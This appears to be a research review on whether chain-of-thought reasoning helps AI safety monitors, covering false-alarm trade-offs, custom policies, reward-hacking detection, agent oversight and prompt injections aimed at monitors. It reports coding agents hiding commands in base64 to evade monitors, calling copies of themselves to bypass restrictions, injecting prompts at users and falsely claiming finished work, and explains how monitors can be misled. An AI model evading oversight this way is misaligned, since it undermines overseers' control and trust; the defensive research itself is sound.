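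In Chegini and colleagues' results for the five chat models, the average was little better than the mode without reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate. It improved recall by at most 1.3 points on three models and reduced it by 1.7 and 3.1 points on the other two, though it kept most or all of the accuracy gained from reasoning. An operator of a safety monitor with a strict limit on false alarms would therefore generate a chain of thought for every item and gain almost nothing in recall.

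The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 60% certain, and repeated this with thresholds up to 99%. This helped mainly when reasoning was on. On ToxicChat, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ's recall at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction may have helped more with reasoning on because a chain of thought gives the model room to apply it. But the models still did better overall with reasoning off.

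Their third approach was to have the model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Reasoning helped here, raising QwQ's average recall at 1% from 10.0% to 15.5%. Both are well below the 30.6% that QwQ reached with the same prompt when the researchers switched reasoning off and read the verdict token's probability. Stated confidence ranked items in much the same order as token probability, with an average correlation above 0.8. But models tend to repeat a few numbers, and if more than 1% of harmless items share the highest number, recall at 1% is zero. This happened on five of the nine sets without reasoning and on four with it.

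Recalibrating such scores doesn't help much. *ConformalGuard* (2026) studies this in phishing detection, using probabilities stated by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Its method compares each new score with the scores of known legitimate messages, which lets an operator cap the rate of false alarms. *ConformalGuard* finds that coarse scores limit what calibration can achieve when that cap is low. Any method that uses only the score must treat two messages with the same score alike, even if only one is an attack.

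### Scoring one chain or many

Every result so far for a monitor that reasons relies on a single chain of thought per item. In principle, the monitor's probability that an item *x* is unsafe is an average over all the chains *r* it might write:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(unsafe | x, r)

A single chain of reasoning is only one sample of those a monitor could produce, so its score may be unrepresentative. Suppose 98% of a monitor's chains would call one message unsafe and 60% would call another unsafe, and that each chain ends with a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. After one chain, both messages will probably score 0.99. Averaged over many chains, the first would score about 0.97 and the second about 0.60, and a threshold could separate them. Scoring only one chain may therefore explain some of the recall that reasoning appears to lose.

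Research on language models that grade other models' answers supports the same conclusion. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score answers from 1 to 9, and compared the judge's most likely score with the average of all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges reasoned first, they concentrated their probability on fewer scores, so the average carried less extra information. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama as judge, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on one benchmark by 2.6 points for the most likely score and by 6.6 points for the average.

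The researchers attribute the narrowing to the judge committing to one chain of reasoning. But they always generated a single chain, choosing the most likely token at each step, and they say they didn't try averaging over many chains.

Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence score. The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

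| Task | Answer probability, no reasoning | Answer probability, reasoning | Agreement of ten, no reasoning | Agreement of ten, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

When the model reasoned, agreement among its answers was a better guide than answer probability on all four tasks, so the scoring method matters. But mathematics was the only task where agreement among ten reasoned answers beat the answer probability from a single pass without reasoning. It did far worse at naming pet breeds, the task most like sorting messages into safe and unsafe, and reasoning also made the model slightly less accurate there. If moderation is the bounded labelling task that Na describes, averaging several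 chains of reasoning might recover part of the loss but still not beat a single pass without reasoning.

Na's own measurements give another reason to doubt that averaging over several chains of thought would help. When Na sampled the chain of thought several times and took a majority vote, the reasoning guard's verdict changed on only 5.08% of items. For a reasoning guard that also handles images, Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that resampling changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. If nearly all chains agree, even on the harmless items that a monitor wrongly flags, averaging can't separate those items from violations. These figures probably understate the disagreement, though, because a seven-to-three vote for "unsafe" leaves the verdict unchanged but would lower an averaged score considerably.

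Averaging ten chains would also give a fairly coarse score. If each chain ends near 0 or 1, the average has only about eleven possible values. If more than 1% of harmless items get ten votes out of ten, even the strictest threshold would still exceed a 1% false alarm rate. Adding the score from a single pass without reasoning could break those ties.

The verdict token may not be the best source of a score. Gulati and Wunder asked models to judge answers to maths problems with a yes or no, then trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations just before the verdict. When an operator could review only 5% of answers, choosing them by the classifier's score caught a larger share of the errors than choosing them by the verdict probability in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. The classifier needed labelled examples, and it did worse when those examples came from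 a different dataset and set-up. Nobody in these studies tried it on a monitor that had written out its reasoning.

None of them measured a safety monitor's recall at 1% false positives after averaging over many chains either, so it's unclear how much of the loss is due to reasoning itself. Averaging wouldn't take much more compute. With the 500-token input and 100-token chain from the earlier cost comparison, a server that reuses its work on the input would process 1,500 tokens for ten chains, 2.5 times the 600 for one. The ten chains could run in parallel, so the delay need not grow much.

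## Whether reasoning helps with subtle and novel violations

Most of the safety benchmarks behind these recall figures use short texts and familiar kinds of harm, so a monitor can do well on them by recognising what it has seen before. Three kinds of violation are harder to recognise, and reasoning might help with each for a different reason.

The first is a violation of a rule that wasn't in the monitor's training data. Suppose the team in the branch example adds a rule against changing the shared server during a release week. The monitor has only the text of this rule and no examples of it being broken.

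A violation can also break a familiar rule in a new way. For example, an agent that is forbidden to delete a branch could overwrite it with an empty one, which destroys the same work without a delete command.

A violation can also consist of many steps that each look harmless on their own. An agent might copy a password file into a project folder, rename it an hour later, and publish the folder at the end of the day.

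### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

A traditional classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples, so a change of policy means new labels and new training. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy and the content together, writes out how the one applies to the other, and then gives its conclusion. With *x* for the content, *P* for the policy, *r* for the chain of thought, *y* for the verdict and θ for the model's weights, the two designs are

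classifier: f_θ(x) → y

gpt-oss-safeguard: f_θ(x, P) → (r, y)

A developer can change a rule by editing *P* without changing θ, so people can share policies as text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, released a set of teen safety policies written as prompts for the model.

OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner by giving it policies to apply and rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with other models. In the multi-policy test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. The other two columns are F1 scores.

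| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are lower than the accuracy on individual policies because one mistake makes the whole item count as wrong. If each item came with five policies (a number chosen for illustration) and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and the base model's 32.5% would mean about 80%.

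Every model in the table is a reasoning model, and OpenAI didn't run gpt-oss-safeguard-120b or its base without a chain of thought. The 14-point gap between the two therefore measures the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of reasoning. The training may also have taught the model how OpenAI's experts label things, which would help on a test they labelled. OpenAI doesn't say whether the test policies were new to the model.

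Running one model at several levels of reasoning effort would have been more informative. OpenAI did this only with general-knowledge exam questions in 14 languages, where gpt-oss-safeguard-120b averaged 78.1% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. As OpenAI points out, those questions don't test classification under a policy.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. Reading the policy is therefore mainly a substitute for labelled examples, and is most useful when a harm is too new or too rare for many to exist. Some of its advantage may disappear once more have been collected.

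### Custom policies with reasoning on and off

The NVIDIA experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues tested the guards they had trained on WildGuardMix with policies from two other benchmarks. DynaGuardrail's policies cover general safety and prompt injection, and ban financial and tax advice. CoSA's policies override ordinary safety rules in particular settings, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

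On Llama, reasoning raised the average from 84.5 to 87.8, but on Gemma it made almost no difference (83.1 to 83.4). The results by benchmark show a clearer pattern. The F1 scores below give each category within a benchmark equal weight. The researchers trained the "switchable" guards to work both with and without reasoning.

| Guard | DynaGuardrail, no reasoning | DynaGuardrail, reasoning | CoSA, no reasoning | CoSA, reasoning |
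|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two separate guards | 88.5 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 88.2 |
| Llama, one switchable guard | 88.9 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemma, two separate guards | 84.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Gemma, one switchable guard | 88.2 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 84.2 |

Reasoning helped in all four comparisons on CoSA and hurt in all four on DynaGuardrail. Sreedhar and colleagues report a small gain on DynaGuardrail for the separate Llama guards, but only because they give the label-only guard's average as 87.1, when its four category scores average 88.5. They attribute the weak result on DynaGuardrail to overlap between its rules and the training categories. That can't be the whole explanation, since reasoning lowered the separate Gemma guards' score by 13 points on the tax-advice rule, which isn't a standard safety category.

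The CoSA result is the best evidence so far that written reasoning helps with new rules. The switchable guards have the same weights in both modes, so the gains of 3.3 and 4.5 points must come from writing out the reasoning. These gains are also larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was one to two points for the Llama guards. Longer reasoning helped more on CoSA, where Llama guards scored 81.8 with no reasoning, 83.7 with one sentence and 88.2 with full-length reasoning. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, one sentence had been enough.

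A plausible reason is that CoSA's policies contradict what the guard learned in training. A guard trained to treat slurs as harmful will tend to flag one immediately, and writing down that this policy permits slurs in a game may prevent that. A ban on tax advice doesn't conflict with the guard's training, and recognizing a tax question takes little reasoning.

More varied training also helps. When the researchers added dialogues with instructions about allowed topics, a reasoning guard's average rose from 87.1 to 89.3. They didn't train a label-only guard on the same dialogues. Doing so might have closed some of the gap between the two guards without any reasoning.

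### Guards trained on thousands of rules

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, took that idea much further. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies for chatbots. Typical rules forbid discounts or limit returns to orders from the last 60 days. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations under policies with a median of ten rules, none of which appear in training. They trained their guard, DynaGuard, on these policies and on standard safety data, with reasoning traces for a third of the examples, and then used reinforcement learning.

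| Guard | DynaBench, no reasoning | DynaBench, reasoning | Six safety benchmarks, no reasoning | Six safety benchmarks, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 72.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 81.1 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 51.1 | 22.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference to DynaGuard's performance on unseen rules, since a gap of 0.6 points is well within chance on 543 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason, scored 70.1, so a guard with enough training on policies can match a capable general model without using a chain of thought itself.

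GuardReasoner did far worse on new rules when it reasoned. Its training traces all work through the same few questions about harm and refusal, so if a chatbot offers a forbidden discount, the guard may well reason that discounts are harmless. A label given without reasoning is less tied to that argument. The result casts some doubt on the claim by Liu and colleagues that reasoning helps a guard handle harms outside its training categories, because a chain of thought can also carry the old policy into a case where it doesn't apply.

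Hoover and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model on their custom policies alone, once with labels only and once with reasoning traces and reinforcement learning. The two versions scored about the same on DynaBench, 75.9 and 75.4. On WildGuard, a standard safety test that this training data didn't cover, the reasoning version scored 68.0 and the label-only version scored 53.2. Reasoning may therefore matter more as the test moves further from the training data. But only the reasoning version had reinforcement learning, on 11,000 examples, which could explain some or all of the gap.

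Long policies are hard for another reason, which has a cheaper remedy. To label the training data, the researchers asked GPT-4o about one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. The guard has the harder job of checking all the rules together. An operator could split the policy in the same way and run one quick check per rule, but the false alarms would add up. With *k* rules, a false positive rate of *f* for each, and independent errors, the combined rate is

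1 − (1 − f)^k

For ten rules at 1% each, that comes to 9.6%.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard for text and images that can answer directly or check the policy rule by rule. Its training data include the same items under edited rules, with new labels when an edit changes the correct verdict, such as an added exemption that makes an unsafe item safe. A guard can't learn these examples by memorising which content is bad. In its slow, rule-by-rule mode, SingGuard was 74.2% accurate when the rules changed, compared with 64.7% for the model it was trained from. That gain combines the effects of training and reasoning.

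SingGuard gives an initial label before it reasons, and its developers noticed that this early verdict can bias the reasoning that follows. They excluded that first token from the reinforcement learning update to reduce its influence on the later answer. An operator who combines a fast check and a reasoning check in one continuous output may face the same problem.

### Familiar rules broken in unfamiliar ways

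There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps monitors catch new methods of breaking old rules. Studies usually test on benchmarks from a different source than the training data, which changes the topics and wording but may not introduce any new methods. ARBITER scored 1.5 points higher than a guard without reasoning on such benchmarks, which is encouraging, but the gains were uneven.

Hoover and colleagues' results also allow a check on whether reasoning helps more with unfamiliar material, because DynaGuard uses the same weights with and without reasoning and its training covered only some of the safety benchmarks. Reasoning raised its F1 by an average of 1.4 points both on the three benchmarks whose sources supplied training data (Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and WildGuard) and on the three others (HarmBench, SafeRLHF and XSTest). If reasoning were especially useful for unfamiliar material,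 the gain should have been larger on the second group.

A disguise that takes several steps to undo would be a stronger test. OpenAI has caught its own coding agents encoding commands in base64, which turns text into unreadable characters, to get around monitors. A reasoning monitor could decode the command piece by piece and then judge it, whereas a single-pass monitor would have to do both at once or treat any encoded command as suspicious. Blocking all encoded commands would catch the disguised ones without reasoning, but it would also flag harmless ones.

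A monitor must detect danger and also judge whether the user authorised the action. When auto mode missed overeager actions, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had allowed.

### Watching a stronger agent

Standard benchmarks reveal little about violations that unfold over many steps. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner on them using only the first 512 tokens of each text, and a record of an agent's work can be many times longer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations, some of which include such records. In some, an agent with access to a copy of OpenAI's code carries out a malicious task alongside a normal one. In others, the agent faces a coding problem that has no honest solution, so if it passes the tests, it must have cheated.

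They score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flips a coin scores a g-mean² of 0.25. Unlike F1, g-mean² doesn't depend on how common violations are. For a monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, g-mean² stays at 0.98, while F1 falls from 0.99 when half the items are violations to about 0.17 when one in a thousand is. The researchers needed a measure unaffected by how common violations are because different agents misbehave at different rates.

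Some of the evaluations ask whether a hint in the prompt influenced the agent's answer. Nobody can label individual answers here, since the agent might have chosen the hinted option anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore run the agent with and without the hint and calculate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

R = [P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)] / P(hinted answer | hint)

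Suppose the agent picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Then R is 0.60/0.85, or 71%, and a monitor gets full marks for recall if it flags at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. This threshold is lenient. If the agent followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed among four options otherwise, the hint caused 94% of the matching answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks.

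In *Monitoring Monitorability*, researchers had several models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and varied how much each one reasoned. According to OpenAI, more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better at higher effort. The paper reports that this held for a weak monitor watching a strong agent. Showing the monitor the agent's chain of thought raised its score, which also rose faster with effort than when the monitor saw only actions and final answers.

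This comparison isolates the effect of more reasoning better than most of the guard comparisons do, because the monitor and the agent stay the same while the amount of reasoning changes. Guan and colleagues report that more reasoning "often" beats less. They didn't include a single-pass monitor trained for the task, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning would beat one.

The measure also doesn't show how a monitor trades off misses against false alarms. A monitor with 95% recall and a 20% false positive rate scores 0.76, and so does one with 77% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but only the second would be usable on ordinary traffic. Guan and colleagues didn't set their monitors' thresholds to a fixed false positive rate. False alarms were the main reason for low scores in several of the misbehaviour tests, though the team reports informally that they haven't been a big problem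 for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Higher effort may therefore improve g-mean² without improving recall at 1% false positives, the measure on which reasoning did so badly for short texts.

What the monitor can see seems to limit what its reasoning can achieve. Access to the agent's chain of thought helps a great deal, but it isn't always enough. In one group of tests, the agent's tools fail and it sometimes pretends to have finished the job. The researchers found that the monitor missed some of these cases, and they point out that such a lie is so simple that the agent probably doesn't need to reason about it. If the agent never wrote the thought down, the monitor can't recover it by reasoning more.

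One remedy is to create more evidence for the monitor. The researchers asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the agents' new chain of thought. This improved detection, though the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agents' answers.

### Finding a pattern across a training run

Some violations can't be seen in any single item. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, a form of reward hacking. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores each answer against written criteria, and the model in training learns to raise its score. If the judge overrates answers with some feature, such as self-praise, the model may learn to add that feature instead of writing better answers.

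The researchers planted the weakness themselves so that they would know when the hacking began. An answer's reward was

reward = honest score + 0.5 × b

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains the chosen feature and 0 if not. They ran eight combinations of task and feature, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six. They dated the start of the hacking from the gap between the two scores and from how often the feature appeared in high-scoring answers. Then they asked several detectors to find that point without access to the honest score.

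Two of the detectors were fixed monitors. Both read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced points in the training run and judged each point separately, but only one saw the reward. The researchers' own detector was an adaptive inspector, an agent that chose which points to read, counted words and phrases with its own code, and kept a record of its hypotheses. All the detectors below used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus.

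| Detector | Runs missed (of 6) | Average error in the runs it caught | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 72 steps | 0.10 million |
| Fixed monitor that sees the reward | 3 | 100 steps | 0.10 million |
| General coding agent | 0 | 33 steps | 2.04 million |
| Adaptive inspector | 0 | 20 steps | 1.67 million |

Unlike the inspector, the fixed monitors could read the reasoning of the model being trained. They still missed all three runs on medical questions, where the rewarded features were a stock closing phrase, a warm tone and self-praise. A friendly closing such as "feel free to ask" is normal in health advice and looks suspicious only when it starts to appear everywhere.

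Comparison matters because weak evidence from separate answers can combine into strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a phrase appears in 20% of ordinary answers and in 80% of answers once the model has learned the trick. One answer with the phrase multiplies the odds of hacking by four, which is weak evidence. Five such answers in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, if the answers are independent. A monitor that judges each point from three answers and then discards them can't combine the evidence this way, however carefully it reasons about each one.

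The general coding agent also caught all six runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from being able to search, count and compare, and less from the inspector's special design. The inspector used about 16 times as many tokens as a fixed monitor, but it did worse when Wang and colleagues limited its tool calls. It then often dated the hacking far too late, and in one run it usually raised no alarm. A fixed monitor with 16 times as many samples might also have done better. The inspector costs only about five cents per training run, so the expense hardly matters.

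All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so it can't measure how often the inspector would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. Including the two runs in which no hacking emerged would have been a first step toward testing this.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its internal monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews 99.9% of the coding traffic from agents inside the company, and that more serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Because the monitor sees the whole session, it can in principle connect the copied password file with the later upload.

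The system has caught agents doing things that checking commands one at a time could easily miss. Besides encoding commands, agents called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and wrote prompt injections aimed at the user. OpenAI says most of the problems come from agents that are too eager to finish a task. It had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

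Real traffic is unlabeled, so OpenAI can't measure the monitor's recall. It reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. This is reassuring about conduct that people notice, but employees would probably overlook subtle violations too. The monitor found no sabotage, which could mean that none took place or that the monitor missed it. The monitor didn't cover the remaining 0.1% of traffic, which came mostly from unusual or local set-ups.

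The results also cannot show how much the monitor's reasoning contributes, because the monitor is a powerful model that sees the full session and the agent's own thoughts. Replaying a sample of sessions, some with planted violations, at different levels of reasoning effort would isolate the effect of reasoning and give an estimate of recall.

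## Whether the monitored content can steer the monitor's reasoning

The text a monitor reads may contain instructions planted to influence its verdict. These injections can come from a web page or file that an agent opens, or from the monitored model itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to get high scores from LLM judges (language models that score other models' answers) produced many injection attempts without an outside attacker.

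To state the worry exactly, split the monitor's input into *u*, which an attacker can't change, and *a*, which the attacker may have written. The policy and the user's request would normally belong to *u*, and a downloaded file to *a*. The probability that a reasoning monitor calls the item unsafe is

P(unsafe | u, a) = Σ_r P(r | u, a) · P(unsafe | u, a, r)

where *r* ranges over the chains of thought it might write. The attacker's text appears in both factors. It can affect which chain the monitor writes, and it can affect the verdict that follows a given chain. A single-pass monitor has no chain, so the attacker can influence its verdict only directly.

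Monitored content could influence the verdict more through the monitor's step-by-step reasoning than directly. If a planted file misstates who owns a branch, the monitor may repeat the false statement as fact in its reasoning, and verdicts tend to agree with the reasoning that precedes them.

The same equation can also be used to argue the opposite. Text that addresses the monitor is evidence of tampering, and a monitor that writes "this passage is an instruction, and the user didn't write it" can use that step in the rest of its reasoning. The attacker's text would then make incriminating chains of reasoning more likely.

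A direct test would inject text into violations that a monitor catches and count how many verdicts change to "safe" with reasoning on and off. Fewer changes with reasoning on would favour the second argument. The test also needs harmless documents that contain instructions, because a monitor that flags every instruction would look robust while blocking ordinary manuals. A researcher could then attach the monitor's reasoning about an attacked item to the same item without the injected text. If the verdict is still wrong, the reasoning is enough to mislead the monitor.

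### Evidence from assistants, agents and judges

Most of the evidence comes from models not acting as safety monitors. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini as general assistants. In one task, the model had to answer a question using a web page containing injected instructions. As the model used more computation for reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

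More reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues write that to resist attacks, a model must separate data from instructions, have a clear policy to follow, know that policy, and be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that extra reasoning helps with the last of these but don't address the other three. A monitor deciding whether "clean up old branches" permits a deletion is often working with an unclear policy.

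In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 12 open models, also acting as general assistants. They controlled how long each model reasoned by cutting it off or forcing it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. This gain may overstate the advantage of reasoning over a single-pass monitor, because a reasoning model cut off after 100 tokens may do worse than a model that never starts to reason.

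They also give a reason to worry about long chains. If every token carries at least a probability *p* of introducing malicious content, the probability that some appears within *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With *p* at 0.1%, the probability is about 10% after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000. Longer chains did contain injected content more often in their tests. But the verdict is what matters for a monitor, and a chain may have to mention an instruction in order to reject it.

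The risk is more direct if a model can act while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues let models call simulated tools while reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Many monitors only return a label, but some can look things up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that approves or rejects actions by the company's coding agent. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

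Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied agents. They replayed each episode up to the step where the agent first read an injection, then reran the rest several times. This let them calculate how much of the outcome the situation had already fixed:

V = Var_s[p(s)] / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

Here p(s) is the share of reruns from situation *s* in which the agent complied, and ȳ is the overall share. V is 1 if all reruns from the same situation have the same outcome. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so the agent's decision after reading the injection was less predictable with reasoning.

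The researchers then cut the chains short and had the agent continue from each cut. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the chain accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%, so the chain helps form the decision, as feared. Noticing the planted instruction wasn't enough for the agent to resist it. The agent had discussed the instruction in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

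*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides the best comparison for judges. It injected text into wrong answers and measured how often a judge's correct verdict flipped. The table shows attack success rates from each study that reports them for the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

| Study | Role of the model | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
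| Wu and colleagues | Assistant | QwQ-32B | about 65% | about 25% |
| Jia and colleagues | Agent | Qwen3-8B | 42% | 32% |
| Jia and colleagues | Agent | Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
| Jia and colleagues | Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues | Agent | Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |
| Subramanian | Judge | GPT-5.6 | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Reasoning helped four of these models and hurt two. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds most robustness to models that are already robust, but Nemotron, which complied with few injections without reasoning, complied with half of them when it reasoned. It may have been too weak to carry out the planted tasks without reasoning. Zaremba's team found that attacks on some tasks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and they suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to do what the attacker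 wants. A monitor doesn't need that much computation to change "unsafe" to "safe", so the increases in attack success seen in agents may overstate the danger to monitors.

The judge result is closer to a monitor's task, but the difference between 2.3% and 1.1% is about three verdicts. The choice of model mattered far more. Among 14 single-pass models built to return probabilities without generating text, the injection's success rate ranged from 0% to 49%. It succeeded 23.3% of the time against Jev 1.14, the fast judge in the driving study. Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model that gave its verdict without reasoning, changed 77.3% of its correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the injection was present, apparently because it counted the added text against the answer. It did this without written reasoning, so a model can recognise tampering in a single pass.

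Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested actual monitors, one of which screens messages to public service chatbots in Singapore. On 929 prompts, including 159 attacks, turning on a short period of internal reasoning lowered F1 for every model. With this reasoning off, the monitors still wrote a structured assessment before the verdict, including an intent category and a critique of their own draft. This format scored higher than a prompt from OpenAI that asks for the verdict directly, although the two prompts differ in other ways. The attacks targeted the chatbots, so the study measures how well monitors recognise attacks but provides little evidence of how well they resist attacks aimed at themselves.

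### What Anthropic leaves out of the monitor's input

Besides the agent's prose, Anthropic withholds the agent's descriptions of its tool calls and all tool outputs from auto mode's monitor. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the tool calls themselves, meaning the commands and other actions the agent requests. In the notation above, this removes most of *a* from the input, which greatly reduces the amount of hostile text that could steer the verdict, whether or not the monitor reasons.

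Anthropic argues that the monitor rarely needs the missing text. If a planted file leads the agent to try to send secrets to an outside address, the monitor can see that the user never asked for this and block it without seeing the file.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the monitor's input, which made the monitor perform worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer record being harder to read and giving the agent's own framing more influence. The monitor had the lowest miss rate when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't see the requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. The overeager set also doesn't measure resistance to injection, so the security case for restricting the monitor's input rests on the design rather than on these results.

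The main drawback is that the monitor can't always tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, it may have found the number with a proper query or made it up, and the two cases look the same to the monitor. In the earlier example with Priya's branch, the listing that linked her to old-search is a tool result, so auto mode's monitor would never see it and couldn't apply the user's condition, however well it reasoned.

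The monitor can still get some of this information in a safer form. For example, auto mode now gives the monitor the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. A short status report leaves less room for planted arguments than the full output of every tool.

The restriction also depends on user messages coming from the user. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's session, so everything the first agent asked for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor on the task before the handover, while the task is still recognisable as the first agent's choice. The monitor runs again when the work comes back, in case an injection has compromised the second agent, but this second check can only attach a warning.

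### The probe that screens tool results

The agent still reads everything the tools return, so a separate probe on Anthropic's servers first scans web pages, files, command output and other tool results. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe passes the content on with a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.

An injection must then get past two defences:

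P(success) = P(agent hijacked despite the probe) × P(monitor allows the action | agent hijacked)

If 1% of injections hijacked the agent (an invented figure) and the monitor missed 5.7% of the resulting actions, as it did with synthetic exfiltration, about six in 10,000 would succeed. Restricting the monitor's input helps keep its miss rate low, because the text that misled the agent doesn't reach the monitor directly. But an attacker could aim for actions that fit the user's request, and the monitor would probably miss more of those. Anthropic's two accounts don't give the probe's error rates.

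An outside test of the whole system can't fill that gap. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review. Without these safeguards, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, while Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of the difference between the two products comes from the agents.

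### Comparing the defences

Restricting the input is the only one of these defences that works the same way for weak and strong monitors. Google also restricts the input in Chrome, where the model that approves an agent's actions sees only metadata about each action and no unfiltered web content. OpenAI's reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives it evidence that auto mode's monitor lacks, such as the listing in Priya's case, but also exposes it to any content in those outputs that could steer its reasoning.

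When a monitor must read hostile text, developers can mark that text as data. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a prompt that labels the text untrusted and instructs the monitor only to analyse it for injections. Marking may work best combined with reasoning. Wu's team credit much of their models' improvement to prompts that explicitly said to ignore instructions in the data, which longer reasoning helped the models to apply. Marking isn't sufficient, however. Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading, but many were still swayed by them, including two of the five most accurate single-pass models.

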